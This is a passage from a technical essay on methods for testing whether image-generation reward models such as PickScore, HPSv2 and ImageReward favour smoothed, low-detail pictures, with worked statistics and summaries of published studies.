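where T is a learned multiplier. They trained PickScore so that a softmax of two scores matched the user's choice, with a tie counting as half a choice for each picture. For two pictures, the softmax is the same as the Bradley–Terry rule. Ma, Shui and colleagues (2025), in *HPSv3*, show that the training losses of PickScore, HPSv2 and ImageReward all reduce to this rule. In principle, then, a difference between two scores is the log-odds of a win for all three.

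Published scores don't always use that scale. *JoLT* (Koroglu, Jeanneret and colleagues, 2026), which presents a method for generating very large pictures, reports average PickScores between 21 and 22 and average HPSv2.1 scores between 0.25 and 0.30. Yuan and colleagues report HPSv2 scores of about 27. A score near 0.3 is probably a similarity that hasn't been multiplied by T. If T is 100, a usual value for this kind of network, an HPSv2.1 lead of 0.01 becomes a lead of 1, which corresponds to a win rate of 73%. Without the multiplication, the same lead looks like a win rate of 50.2%.

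This also matters when combining reward models. *TTS-VAR* (2025) applies a softmax to HPS and ImageReward scores separately before averaging them, because their ranges differ. The softmax puts both sets of scores between 0 and 1, but HPS would have little influence on the average if its scores lacked the multiplier.

HPSv3 needs an extra step because it predicts a mean and a spread for each score. The win rate is the Bradley–Terry probability averaged over both score distributions, which pulls it towards 50%. If the means differ by 1 and each score has a standard deviation of 1, the win rate is about 68%, compared with 73% from the means alone.

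When the scale is uncertain, the tester can take ordinary pairs with human labels and find the k that makes 1 / (1 + e^−kd) best predict the choices, where d is the score difference. The same k then converts score differences for the controlled pairs into probabilities. The exchange rate between blur and noise needs no conversion, because it depends only on which amounts of each lower one model's score equally.

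The tester should average these probabilities rather than count how often the smoother picture scores higher. Suppose the smoother picture scores 0.05 higher in every pair. Counting gives a win rate of 100%, while the average probability is 51%, and only the average is comparable with a human win rate. The count is still worth reporting, because a system that keeps the highest-scoring picture would choose the smoother one every time.

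### Inherited and added bias

Suppose annotators choose the smoother picture in 55% of equal-error pairs and the reward model scores it higher in 65%. The log-odds are 0.20 and 0.62, so the human preference can account for 0.20 of the model's 0.62. The remaining 0.42 needs another explanation.

One possible explanation is a correlation in the training pairs. If the generators that draw better hands also make smoother pictures, the reward model may learn to reward smoothness along with better hands.

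Selecting labels by confidence can also exaggerate a preference. Ma and colleagues used newly annotated pairs to train HPSv3 only if confidence in the annotators' choice exceeded 95%. Like majority labels, such pairs can make a mild preference look strong, although more than half of the 1.5 million training pairs came from older datasets and Midjourney users' choices. The annotators also had to agree with professional artists on at least 16 of 20 test pairs, and their instructions listed "the degree of detail finesse" as something to consider. A human comparison group for HPSv3 should therefore include people similar to these annotators and give them the same instructions. Otherwise, a difference between the annotators and the comparison group could look like a bias that the model added.

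If the model shows a smaller bias than people do, it may have failed to learn their preference, or its input may lack the detail on which they based their choices.

Koroglu and colleagues' results allow a rough comparison of this kind. They collected 2,700 human judgements comparing JoLT's pictures with those of three other methods. The last column below converts the difference in average PickScore into a win rate.

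| JoLT compared with | People found JoLT more detailed | People found JoLT more appealing | PickScore lead | Implied win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SEGA | 77% | 68% | +0.31 | 58% |
| DemoFusion | 76% | 46% | −0.25 | 44% |
| ResDiT | 76% | 71% | +0.39 | 60% |

In each row, PickScore favours the method that people prefer, though people's slight preference for DemoFusion over JoLT could be chance (JoLT's win rate was 46.3% ± 5.7 points). The DemoFusion row shows that people can recognise that a picture is more detailed without liking it more. None of this measures smoothing bias, because the methods produce different pictures and there is no reference. Equal-error pairs would remove both problems. The human judgements also cover 120 prompts while the scores cover 200, which could be fixed by scoring exactly the pairs that people judged.

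### The text prompt

A reward model for generated pictures scores how well a picture suits a prompt as well as how good it looks. The prompt doesn't cancel when the tester subtracts two PickScores, because the difference is

T × text vector · (image vector of A − image vector of B)

The same loss of detail can raise the score under one prompt and lower it under another, so the tester should score every pair with three captions: a plain one, one that asks for fine detail and one that asks for soft focus. A higher score for the smoother picture may be correct under "soft focus". If the smoother picture still scores higher when the prompt asks for visible knit, the score does not reflect the request. The words about texture should come early in the caption, since CLIP-based models process only the first 77 tokens (words or parts of words).

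Guo, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, tested how reward models respond to requests for unattractive pictures. They generated one picture from an ordinary prompt and another from a version that asked for qualities such as poor lighting or missing background detail. The reward models scored both pictures against the second prompt. A language model, whose judgements agreed well with human ones, decided which picture fitted that prompt better. HPSv3 gave the better-fitting picture the higher score only 38% of the time, compared with 57% for HPSv2.1, 76% for ImageReward and 85% for PickScore.

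They also collected 2,928 deliberately unconventional photographs and generated a clean picture of the same subject for each. Even when the prompt described the photograph's style, HPSv3 scored the clean picture 5.9 points higher on average. The gap was about 8 points for intentional blur and 13.2 for analogue degradation. This is evidence that HPSv3 doesn't generally favour blur. The gaps can't be used to calculate an exchange rate, because the amounts of damage aren't matched and the two pictures differ in much more than detail.

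### Control models

A reward model's bias may come from the network it was built on. According to *ReNO* (2024), PickScore and HPSv2.1 start from a large version of CLIP, and ImageReward starts from BLIP, another network that matches pictures with text. To check for this, the tester can score the same pairs with the original network. If the original CLIP gives the smoother picture a win rate of 58% and PickScore gives it 59%, preference training can explain little of PickScore's bias.

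In Guo and colleagues' test, the controls CLIP-L and BLIP-L chose the better-fitting picture 91% and 97% of the time, more often than any of the preference-trained models. Fairly small networks could therefore match pictures to the prompts, which suggests that preference training caused much of the other models' failure. But PickScore and HPSv2.1 started from a different version of CLIP, so part of the gap could come from the network. Kirstain and colleagues compared PickScore with its original CLIP-H network, but on ordinary preferences, where PickScore predicted users' choices with 70.5% accuracy and CLIP-H with 60.8%.

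HPSv3 starts from Qwen2-VL, a language model that accepts pictures but has no built-in picture score to use as a control. Ma and colleagues trained the same network on different preference datasets, and different networks on the same data, but compared only their accuracy. Without that control, a tester could give all these versions the controlled pairs and compare their biases. A bias that changes with the dataset probably comes from the labels, while one that changes with the network probably comes from the network or its input size.

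### Input size

A picture 1,024 pixels wide can show patterns with up to 512 cycles across its width, since each cycle needs a light pixel and a dark one. After a reward model shrinks it to 224 pixels, the limit is 112 cycles, so the model's input can't represent the top 78% of the original frequency range along each axis.

| Reward model | Input width | Top part of the range lost from a 1,024-pixel picture | White noise variance left from 25 |
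|---|---|---|---|
| PickScore | 224 | 78% | about 1.2 |
| HPSv2.1 | 224 | 78% | about 1.2 |
| ImageReward | 224 | 78% | about 1.2 |
| HPSv3 | 448 | 56% | about 4.8 |

Koroglu and colleagues give the input size for the first three models, and Ma and colleagues report training HPSv3 at 448 by 448 pixels. The noise figures assume that the software averages neighbouring pixels as it shrinks the picture. Software that skips pixels instead would leave the variance at 25, so the tester should use the developer's resizing code.

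Shrinking the picture to 224 pixels hides fine blur in much the same way. A Gaussian blur with a spread of one pixel removes more than 99% of the contrast of the finest pattern in the original, but only about 21% for the finest pattern that survives the shrinking and about 6% for patterns twice as coarse as that. The version of CLIP behind PickScore then divides the small picture into patches of 14 by 14 pixels, each covering 64 by 64 pixels of the original.

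Shrinking can also make the errors in an equal-error pair unequal. If the blur affected only frequencies above the new limit, the shrunken blurred picture has almost no error, while the noisy one still has an error of 1.2. A higher score for the blurred picture would then be correct at that size. The tester should measure both errors again after resizing and make another set of pairs with equal error at the model's input size. The blur for this set has to be several times wider, because one pixel at 224 covers about 4.6 original pixels.

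The original pairs show how the model treats the full-size pictures developers will give it, and the rematched pairs show how it treats detail that its input can contain. A further check is to show people the shrunken pairs, enlarged again for viewing. If their choices now agree with the model's scores, lost resolution probably explains the earlier disagreement.

A larger input can help. *Pinterest Canvas* (2026) describes reward models that detect defects in product pictures after a generator has extended the background. The developers raised the input size from 224 by 224 to 416 by 608 to capture fine detail. Giving the models the original picture as well as the generated one improved defect detection. The original would be especially useful for detecting smoothing because it shows which detail is missing from the output.

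### Indifference and a preference for smoothness

In an equal-error pair, a reward model that penalises noise but is insensitive to detail will score the blurred picture higher. A model that rewards smoothness will do the same, so these pairs can't show which kind of model is being tested. The two-series test distinguishes them because, as blur increases, the score stays flat if the model is insensitive to detail and rises if it rewards smoothness.

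To establish indifference, the tester should decide in advance what score difference is negligible, such as 0.05 in log-odds in either direction, which corresponds to win rates from about 49% to 51%. If the whole 95% interval for the average score difference lies within that range, the model is indifferent for practical purposes. Scoring takes little compute and normally gives the same result each time, so the tester can use thousands of source pictures to narrow the interval.

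A reward model that gives no weight to detail can still let a generator lose it. *Rethinking Visual Reasoning in Text-to-Image Reward Modeling* (2026) describes the usual form of training, in which developers update a generator towards higher reward while a penalty keeps it close to its starting version. Suppose an update makes colours more appealing, which raises the reward by 0.2, but also cuts the detail gain from 1 to 0.6. A reward model that gave 1 point per unit of detail gain would deduct 0.4, so the update would lower the total reward. A model that gave detail no weight would deduct nothing, and only the penalty would count against the update. The penalty covers every kind of change, so developers who weaken it to allow better colours also weaken the protection for detail.

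*Reward-Instruct* (2025) reports a problem of this kind, in which directly optimising rewards trained at about 224 pixels has difficulty preserving fine detail in 1,024-pixel pictures. Adding a second training signal made the pictures clearer. This signal compares the original generator with a copy trained on low-resolution pictures and pushes outputs away from the low-resolution look. But clearer pictures don't necessarily contain more true detail, and a reward model that is indifferent to fine detail doesn't penalise invented texture either. With such a reward model, whether training smooths the pictures or adds false detail depends on the generator and the training method.

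### The optimisation test

Scoring fixed pairs can't reveal every change a generator might make that would raise its score. An optimisation test looks for these changes by adjusting pictures to increase their reward and measuring their detail before and after. Changing pixels directly works poorly because the search can find faint patterns that raise the score but don't resemble anything a generator would produce. Training a generator is the most realistic method, but it also takes the most compute.

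*ReNO* offers a compromise. It uses generators that turn random starting noise into a picture in one step, and leaves the generator itself unchanged. The program calculates how a small change to the starting noise would affect the score, changes the noise in the direction that raises it, and repeats:

new noise = old noise + step size × gradient of (regularisation + λ × reward)

The regularisation term keeps the noise similar to the random noise that the generator expects, and λ sets the weight of the reward.

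Abdel Magid, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Bias at the End of the Score*, used this method to look for demographic bias. They optimised pictures from three generators for 100 steps, using plain CLIP and several reward models, including PickScore, HPS and ImageReward. Optimising with PickScore raised the rate of sexualised pictures by 19% for female subjects and 7% for male ones. In another experiment, they started from pictures of people of different races and used prompts that didn't mention race. Of the pictures that a classifier initially labelled non-White, it labelled 89% White after optimisation with HPS, 76% with ImageReward and 36% with CLIP. When they optimised for lower reward instead, the classifier's labels for non-White subjects were more stable.

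*Bias at the End of the Score* includes a baseline, Incompression, that uses no human preferences. According to the main text, it maximises high-frequency content. But the supplement sets the reward to 1 − S, where S is roughly the share of high-frequency coefficients above a small threshold, and maximising that reward would make pictures smoother. The discrepancy makes little difference to the demographic findings for the reward models themselves, but it would reverse the meaning of the baseline in a smoothing test.

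A smoothing test could keep most of this design but would need other measurements. Text-to-image pictures have no original to compare against, and the picture before optimisation is a poor substitute because the search can move objects or even change the person shown. A restoration program that takes random starting noise is a better choice. The tester can give it damaged versions of known originals, optimise the noise, and measure detail gain, added variation and error against the original at each step.

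For text-to-image generators, the tester can measure only high-frequency energy, preferably with baselines that push it in both directions. Suppose the energy starts at 100, and the baselines show that the search can lower it to 40 or raise it to 180. A reward model that lowers it to 85 has moved the pictures a quarter of the way to the smoothest result the search can reach. If the energy falls both when the search raises the reward and when the reverse search lowers it, the search itself is probably smoothing the pictures. If the energy falls in one direction and rises in the other, the reward is the more likely cause.

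Other changes can hide or imitate a change in detail:

- *Guidance Matters* (2026) found that HPSv2 scores kept rising with the guidance scale, a setting that makes a generator follow its prompt more strongly, even after quality began to fall. In one set of 20 prompts, the scores had a significant positive correlation with colour saturation for 14.
- *Beyond VLM-Based Rewards* (2026) reports that long optimisation pushed pictures towards anime and illustration when the prompt didn't specify a photograph. Illustrations have less fine texture, so this could look like smoothing.
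- *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found that training on many different rewards produced unrealistic pictures full of artefacts, which could raise high-frequency energy without adding useful detail.

The tester can limit these problems by asking for photographs, holding guidance constant and measuring saturation. The tester can also repeat the search with a less erratic version of the reward. *Reward Sharpness-Aware Fine-Tuning for Diffusion Models* (2026) gives an example in which ordinary training raised the HPSv2.1 score but lowered other measures and visual quality. Flattening the reward model's response to small changes in the picture and in its parameters improved all the measures. If detail is still lost with the flattened reward, the loss is less likely to come from a quirk that the search exploited.

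### Selecting the best of n samples

A test that uses selection alone takes less compute. The tester generates n pictures from each prompt, keeps the one the reward model scores highest, and compares its detail with the average detail of all n. This needs no gradients, and every picture is an ordinary output of the generator.

If scores and detail are jointly normal, with a correlation of −0.2 within a prompt, choosing the highest-scoring of 16 pictures lowers detail by about 0.35 standard deviations on average, because the highest of 16 scores is on average 1.77 standard deviations above the mean. Choosing the best of 64 lowers detail by about 0.47. A test with 16 pictures per prompt would need about 60 prompts to have roughly an 80% chance of detecting the effect.

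Selection can change outputs as much as training does. *ImageReward* (2023) compared the two methods using human judgements on real users' prompts. The table shows how often people preferred each method's output to an ordinary output from the same generator.

| Reward model | Best of 64 | Fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| HPS | 67% | 53% |
| PickScore | 72% | 57% |
| ImageReward | 73% | 58% |

These figures show that selection substantially affected what people saw, but they don't show whether the selected pictures had more or less detail. A tester could find out by measuring detail in all 64 pictures and comparing the ones that each reward model selects, with random selection as a control. Yuan and colleagues used a similar control in training. Random pairs left one inpainting program's average HPSv2 score almost unchanged (from 27.51 to 27.50), while pairs chosen by HPSv2 raised it to 27.82.

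As in the optimisation test, a restoration program makes the result easier to interpret. The tester draws n restorations of the same damaged picture and measures each against the original. If the restorations the reward model selects have lower detail gain but no less error than the average draw, accuracy can't explain the choice. If they have more added variation and more error, the reward model is favouring false detail.

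The test should use the generator that developers plan to train. *HPSv3++* (2026) reports that HPSv3 underrated some high-quality pictures and gave high scores to some poor or off-topic ones when comparing generators of widely different ability, so a result from an older generator may not apply to a newer one. Selection also can't test pictures that the generator almost never produces. Training can gradually make such pictures common, so a reward model that passes this test with 64 samples could still cause a loss of detail.

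## Correlating reward scores with known error

Best-of-n selection looks only at the restoration that the reward model scores highest. A tester can use the same restorations to check whether the whole ranking follows accuracy. For each damaged picture, they rank perhaps 16 restorations once by squared error and once by reward. Spearman's rank correlation compares the two rankings:

ρ = 1 − 6 × (sum of d²) / (n³ − n)

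Here n is the number of outputs and d is the difference between an output's two ranks, both counted from the lowest value. A ρ of −1 means that the reward falls every time the error rises, which is what a developer wants. A positive ρ means that less accurate outputs tend to score higher.

The ρ from one picture is very uncertain. If reward and error are unrelated, its standard error with 16 outputs is 1/√15, or about 0.26. Averaging ρ over 100 pictures cuts this to about 0.026.

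### Correlating within each input

The tester has to calculate ρ for each picture separately and then average the results, because pooling outputs from different pictures can reverse the sign of ρ. In this made-up example, three programs restore a photograph of a plain wall and one of a meadow.

| Program | Wall: error | Wall: reward | Meadow: error | Meadow: reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 1.3 | 60 | 2.3 |
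| 2 | 20 | 1.2 | 70 | 2.2 |
| 3 | 30 | 1.1 | 80 | 2.1 |

Within each picture, the reward falls as the error rises, so ρ is −1 for both. When all six outputs are ranked together, the sum of d² is 16 and ρ is +0.54. The combined ρ is positive because the meadow has more detail to get wrong, so all its restorations have larger errors than the wall's, and this reward model happens to score meadows above walls.

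Pooling can also make a bad reward model look good. If the model scored walls above meadows and always gave the worst restoration of each the highest score, the pooled ρ would be −0.54, while ρ within each input would be +1. Training compares outputs for the same input, so only the correlation within inputs matters. *Of Human Criteria and Automatic Metrics*, a 2022 benchmark of scores for computer-written stories, also correlates within each prompt before averaging and describes the result as a measure of how well a score would serve as a reward.

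Research on machine translation shows how much pooling can inflate a measure's correlation with human scores. DiIanni and Deutsch (2025), in *Don't Sweat the Small Stuff*, compared automatic measures of English-to-German translation with human error annotations. One was a dummy measure that used only the English text, so it gave every translation of a sentence the same score. Its pooled correlation with the human scores was 0.262, higher than the 0.149 for BLEU, a standard measure that compares a translation with a reference. Among translations of the same sentence, the dummy's correlation was zero. A reward model could similarly achieve a respectable pooled correlation by detecting which pictures are hard to restore.

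Averaging within-input correlations has a weakness when each input has few outputs. DiIanni and Deutsch point out that if all the translations of a sentence are perfect except for one trivial slip, that slip becomes an extreme value. They instead take the differences between every two outputs for the same input and correlate the differences from all inputs together. If every picture has the same number of outputs, this is equivalent to subtracting each picture's average error and average reward before pooling. Pictures whose restorations differ greatly count for more than pictures whose restorations are nearly identical. But a single extreme value can distort the pooled correlation, so it is worth reporting alongside the average ρ.

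### When smoothness explains the correlation

A correlation with the right sign may still come from smoothness. Suppose a tester finds these correlations within pictures:

- reward and error: −0.20
- reward and smoothness: 0.50
- smoothness and error: −0.40

The reward seems to follow accuracy, if only weakly. The partial correlation shows what remains of that relation after removing the part that smoothness accounts for. With R for reward, e for error and S for smoothness, it is

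[r(R, e) − r(R, S) × r(S, e)] / √[(1 − r(R, S)²) × (1 − r(S, e)²)]

= [−0.20 − (0.50 × −0.40)] / √(0.75 × 0.84) = 0

Among outputs that are equally smooth, the more accurate ones score no higher. Smoother outputs in this set happen to be more accurate, with a correlation of −0.40 between smoothness and error. A score that depended only on smoothness would therefore still have a correlation of 0.50 × −0.40 = −0.20 with error, which matches what the tester found. Accuracy alone can't explain the scores, because a score that depended only on accuracy would have a correlation of −0.20 × −0.40 = 0.08 with smoothness, far below the observed 0.50. With error held constant, the partial correlation between reward and smoothness is 0.47.

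The −0.20 correlation is still real, so choosing the highest-scoring of these outputs would tend to lower the error. The danger arises when a generator can smooth more than the tested outputs do. For example, the reference's detail in one band might have a variance of 100, and the input might have added speckle with a variance of 60. A simple denoiser multiplies everything in the band by g, so its error is (1 − g)² × 100 + g² × 60.

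| g | Error |
|---|---|
| 1 | 60 |
| 0.8 | 42.4 |
| 0.625 | 37.5 |
| 0.4 | 45.6 |
| 0 | 100 |

A tester who sampled only mild settings, with g between 0.7 and 1, would find that smoother outputs are always more accurate. But a generator trained to maximise smoothness would flatten the surface completely, leaving more error than in the untouched input.

The partial correlation is reliable only if the smoothness measure is accurate. If the measure has a correlation of 0.8 with true smoothness, the two correlations involving smoothness shrink to 0.40 and −0.32, and the partial correlation becomes −0.08 instead of zero. The reward would then appear to follow accuracy slightly when it doesn't. This is a reason to use detail gain rather than file size or high-frequency energy. The formula also assumes that the relationships are linear.

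A tester who doubts that assumption can group each picture's outputs by smoothness and correlate reward with error within each group. *A Critical Look at Meta-evaluating Summarisation Evaluation Metrics* (2024) describes a version of this method for summaries. It groups summaries with nearly the same human rating for one quality, then averages the groups' correlations, weighted by group size.

A reward model can respond to added variation even when the true partial correlation is zero. Among outputs with equal detail gain, error differs only through added variation, which includes both speckle and invented texture. If a reward model penalises speckle but favours invented texture, the two responses could cancel out and leave a partial correlation near zero.

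### When a real relation stays hidden

A weak correlation may only mean that the outputs were too alike. If a selection of outputs has a fraction u of the original spread in error, a correlation of r becomes roughly

r × u / √(1 − r² + r²u²)

A correlation of r = −0.60 between reward score and error weakens to −0.18 when the spread in error is cut to a quarter. This happens because the remaining differences in error are small compared with everything else that affects the score, even though the reward model is unchanged.

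In *Fine-Grained Image Quality Assessment for Perceptual Image Restoration*, Sheng, Pan and colleagues (2025) found that PSNR had a rank correlation of 0.42 with human ratings across a large dataset of damaged and restored pictures. When they divided the pictures into five bands by rating, the correlation within each band ranged from 0.07 to 0.32. They conclude that existing measures can't reliably judge fine differences. But the narrow range of ratings in each band could explain the whole fall. If the ratings were spread evenly, each band would have a fifth of the overall spread, and the formula predicts a correlation of about 0.09, which is lower than the five bands' average of 0.17. The same thing happens with text. *A Critical Look* reports that ROUGE-1, which counts shared words, has almost no correlation with human judgements when the summarising systems have similar scores.

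Restorations that differ only in their starting noise often have similar errors. The tester can widen the range by adding outputs from other programs, averages of several draws, and blends. The tester should also publish the spread of the errors, since a few very bad outputs would make almost any reward model look accurate.

A tester should choose pictures by how much the error varies across their outputs. Dropping pictures whose rewards vary little would remove exactly those on which the reward does not change with accuracy. *OARS* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) filters by reward when training a program that enlarges pictures. It discards groups of outputs whose rewards are high on average but vary little, because such groups contribute almost nothing to training.

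A poor error measure can also hide a relation, or even reverse it. In *Toward Generalized Image Quality Assessment*, Chen, Wu and colleagues (2025) enlarged 100 small pictures with two regression-based programs, which tend to produce smooth results, and eight generative programs, which add plausible texture. For each picture, at least ten people judged every pairing of the ten enlargements and the original. The table shows how often two error measures gave the better score to the picture people preferred.

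| Measure | Regression-based programs | Generative programs | All pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| PSNR | 80.7% | 41.7% | 34.7% |
| LPIPS | 82.0% | 63.9% | 65.8% |

People usually chose the picture with more squared error. A reward model that predicted their choices perfectly would therefore correlate poorly with squared error and well with LPIPS.

The first column probably overstates agreement with people's choices. Its percentages all fall on thirds of a point, which suggests three pairs per picture, two of them involving the original. PSNR always favours the original, so it matches people's choices on those pairs whenever they think the enlarged version looks worse. If the generative column also includes the originals, PSNR matched only about 10% of choices between a regression-based picture and a generative one. That would mean people overwhelmingly chose textured pictures over smoother, more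 accurate ones, which is the opposite of a smoothing bias. However, they saw only the two pictures, so they couldn't check whether the texture matched the original.

The reference may also be flawed. Chen and colleagues ran a generative enhancer on nearly 30,000 photographs, six times each, and raters judged about 42% of the results better than the original photograph. PSNR matched the raters' preference 92.1% of the time when they preferred the original, but only 18.2% when they preferred the enhanced version. If the photograph was noisy or out of focus, the enhanced version may be closer to the scene, so its distance from the photograph may not be error. If the enhancer invented attractive texture, the distance is error that raters liked. Distinguishing these explanations would require a better reference, such as a sharper photograph of the same scene.

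### Missing and extra edges in 3D models

Lost and invented details are easier to count in a wireframe, which models a building as corner points and the edges that join them. Recall is the share of true edges that a reconstruction contains, so it falls when the reconstruction misses edges. Precision is the share of the reconstruction's edges that are true, so it falls when the reconstruction adds false ones.

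In *Explaining Human Preferences via Metrics for Structured 3D Reconstruction*, Langerman, Huang and colleagues (2025) asked 18 people to compare pairs of wireframe reconstructions of the same building. Eleven were professional 3D modellers, four were computer vision researchers and three did no 3D modelling in their work. They saw the true wireframe superimposed on both reconstructions, could rotate the view, and chose the reconstruction that matched it more closely. Most judged about 3,500 pairs. Some of the reconstructions came from a competition, and the researchers made others by damaging the true wireframe.

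People's choices agreed more with recall than with precision. This held for both groups of raters, one more concerned with corners and the other with edges. The table shows how often damaged versions of the true models won their comparisons.

| Damage | Low | Medium | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extra edges | 88% | 86% | 83% |
| Missing corners, with their edges | 78% | 63% | 64% |

This is evidence against a preference for simpler outputs among people who could see the ground truth. It doesn't show how much added structure they would judge to be as bad as a given amount of missing structure, because the researchers didn't match the two amounts. For example, deleting one corner also removes every edge attached to it.

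Langerman and colleagues suggest that raters had this preference because a modeller can delete a wrong edge but may have no way to work out where a missing one should go. The result may not carry over to pictures, since a radiologist can't delete an invented shadow from a scan so easily. The raters' tolerance for invention was also limited, and they often ranked an empty reconstruction slightly above one that was completely wrong. Despite the raters' preference, the researchers recommend scoring competitions with a combination of precision and recall. A dense grid of edges would have perfect recall and be useless, and a generator trained on recall alone could learn to produce one.

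### Rewards that combine error with appearance

Some developers put measured error directly into the reward. Two projects on super-resolution, which enlarges a picture and fills in the missing detail, did this without collecting human labels for training.

Yi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *GDPO-SR*, generate six outputs for each small picture by changing the noise fed to the program. They score each output with PSNR and with MANIQA and MUSIQ, two neural networks that judge appearance without a reference. After rescaling each measure to run from 0 to 1 within the six outputs, they calculate

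reward = a × PSNR + (1 − a) × (average of MANIQA and MUSIQ)

where a is the share of the picture that is smooth, judged from brightness gradients in small patches. The weights apply to scores for the whole picture, not to each region separately. In a picture that is 80% foliage, an output with the best appearance and the worst PSNR of the six would earn 0.8, and one with the opposite record 0.2. Accuracy therefore counts least in the pictures with the most fine detail to lose or invent.

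They also trained versions with other rewards and tested them on real photographs. Lower is better for LPIPS, and higher is better for MUSIQ and for CLIPIQA, which also measures appearance.

| Reward | LPIPS | MUSIQ | CLIPIQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 0.2689 | 69.06 | 0.6617 |
| PSNR only | 0.2642 | 67.68 | 0.6359 |
| Appearance only | 0.2866 | 69.80 | 0.6914 |
| Both, equal weights | 0.2660 | 68.42 | 0.6331 |
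| Both, weighted by smooth area | 0.2675 | 69.42 | 0.6760 |

Training on PSNR alone brought outputs closer to the originals but worsened their appearance scores, as smoothing would. Training on appearance alone had the opposite effect, as invented detail would. Yi and colleagues say that equal weights did worse on every measure than adaptive weights based on smooth area, but their figures show a slightly lower (better) LPIPS with equal weights. The adaptive weights improved appearance but not accuracy. Yi and colleagues didn't measure detail gain or added variation and ran no human study, so smoothing and invented detail are likely but unconfirmed explanations.

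Their results also show that the sign of a correlation can depend on how a tester generates outputs. Raising the strength of the injected noise lowered PSNR from 25.85 to 25.48 and then 24.84 decibels, while MUSIQ rose from 68.09 to 69.42 and then 70.14. Outputs made this way would suggest that MUSIQ rewards error. At a fixed strength, however, changing the random noise sometimes improved both scores. This helps explain how training with the full reward could raise both MUSIQ and PSNR, the latter by 0.23 decibels, or about 5% less squared error.

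In *DP2O-SR*, Wu, Sun and colleagues (2025) generated 64 outputs for each of 30,000 pictures and scored them with three measures that use the original and six that don't, not including PSNR. They rescaled every measure within each picture, so differences between pictures couldn't affect the ranking, and gave the two sets of measures equal weight. They then paired top-ranked outputs with bottom-ranked ones and trained on these pairs as if people had labelled them. For a smaller generator based on Stable Diffusion, they used the top and bottom 8 of 32 outputs, and for a larger one based on FLUX, the top and bottom 4 of 64.

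In their example pictures, a reward built only from measures that use the original produced oversmoothed results, and one built only from measures that don't use it produced invented detail. Equal weights didn't fully preserve accuracy either. On real photographs, training the smaller generator improved all six appearance measures but worsened two of the three that use the original. Its PSNR fell from 23.61 to 22.49 decibels, which means squared error rose by about 29%. The larger generator's PSNR barely changed (23.58 to 23.49).

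Ten people compared each generator's outputs from before and after training, using 20 scenes per generator. They preferred the trained version 67.5% of the time for the smaller generator and 69.5% for the larger one. As in the human study in *RefReward-SR* (2026), they saw the low-resolution input but not the original. The smaller generator's result suggests that people accepted extra error when the picture looked better, which is the opposite of favouring smoothness. But people preferred the larger generator's trained version about as often, with almost no loss of PSNR, so the extra error wasn't necessarily what they liked.

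Zhao and colleagues object that outputs differing only in random noise vary mainly in meaningless texture, so training on them teaches a program to produce artefacts. This is the narrow-range problem again, and rescaling makes it worse by setting the gap between the best and worst output to 1, however small it was. In their study, 27 researchers viewed results for 12 pictures, and 47.6% of the votes went to OARS and 27.7% to DP2O-SR. The two systems differ in generator, reward and training method, so the votes don't show that the variety of outputs caused OARS's lead.

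Their reward handles invention differently, by multiplying the improvement in appearance by a factor that depends on fidelity and on the quality of the input. For an output with a fidelity of 0.8 out of 1, the reward keeps 88% of the improvement if the input's quality was rated 4 out of 5, and 97% if it was rated 1. The penalty for low fidelity is therefore weakest for badly damaged inputs, where a program has to invent the most.

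### What needs controlled pairs

Correlation measures how reward and error vary together in a generator's actual outputs, which controlled pairs can't do. If those outputs cover a wide range of error and reward rises with error under several error measures, that is reason enough not to train this generator on this reward. A negative correlation is weaker evidence, because on its own it can't show whether accuracy or smoothness earned the higher scores. When accuracy and smoothness are closely linked in the outputs, even the partial correlation will be too imprecise to help.

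The tester can vary detail and error independently by constructing the outputs. Nine versions of each picture cover every combination of three levels of detail gain and three levels of error. The table gives the variance of the noise to add for each combination, assuming a reference variance of 100 in the band.

| Detail gain | Error 25 | Error 50 | Error 75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25 | 50 | 75 |
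| 0.75 | 18.75 | 43.75 | 68.75 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 25 | 50 |

Each row contains the same three errors, so smoothness and error are uncorrelated across the grid. A score based only on smoothness therefore won't correlate with error, and a score based only on accuracy won't correlate with smoothness.

A reward model that penalises noise and ignores detail can look as if it rewards both accuracy and smoothness. In this grid, its score would have a correlation of about −0.89 with error and 0.44 with smoothness. The blur series from the two-series test will identify such a model. The tester should also repeat the grid with invented texture in place of noise.

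## What tests of image-generation reward models have reported

The claim that reward models for generated images favour smooth, low-detail images has already been published, but it doesn't come from controlled pairs. Shen, Li and colleagues (2025) make it in *Directly Aligning the Full Diffusion Trajectory with Fine-Grained Human Preference*, which introduces SRPO, a method for training image generators. They write that HPSv2 favours reddish tones, PickScore purple images and ImageReward overexposed areas, and that earlier work found that these models tend to prefer smoothed images with little detail. For the claim about smoothness, they cite the release of FLUX.1 Krea, an image generator that Krea developed with Black Forest Labs, and a paper on two new scoring models.

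### Krea's remark about soft textures

In its 2025 post about the release, Krea tries to explain the "AI look" of generated pictures, such as waxy skin and blurred backgrounds. According to the blog post *the rise of opinionated models* (2025), which quotes Krea's post at length, Krea found LAION Aesthetics "highly biased towards depicting women, blurry backgrounds, overly soft textures, and bright images". LAION Aesthetics scores a picture without using a prompt, and developers often use it to choose training images. It isn't one of the three reward models that Shen and colleagues name.

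*BFL & Krea Release Major Open-Source Image Model Focused on Ultra-Realistic Details*, a summary of Krea's post, lists LAION Aesthetics alongside PickScore, ImageReward and HPSv2. It notes that many such scorers work on small images. The remark about soft textures applies only to LAION Aesthetics, and neither the post nor the summary gives a measurement to support it.

Krea may well be right about this scorer. *The Algorithmic Gaze* (2026), an independent audit, also found, as Krea had, that the scorer disproportionately kept images whose captions mention women. The audit covered about 1.2 billion images in the LAION-Aesthetics dataset and some 330,000 from two art datasets. In the art datasets, the scorer rated realistic landscapes, cityscapes and portraits most highly. But these findings concern subjects and styles, so they don't show whether the scorer favours soft images.

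Single examples of the AI look are hard to interpret. For the blog post, a language model described several photographs, and the author gave each description to an OpenAI generator and to FLUX.1 Krea. For one portrait, the OpenAI generator produced shiny, smooth skin and a heavily blurred background. The description had asked for a shallow depth of field with soft bokeh, so the generator was partly following its prompt. People also use "AI look" for different faults. Black Forest Labs' *FLUX.1 Krea [dev]*, the announcement of FLUX.1 Krea, describes the problem as oversaturation.

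### The argument from mutual information

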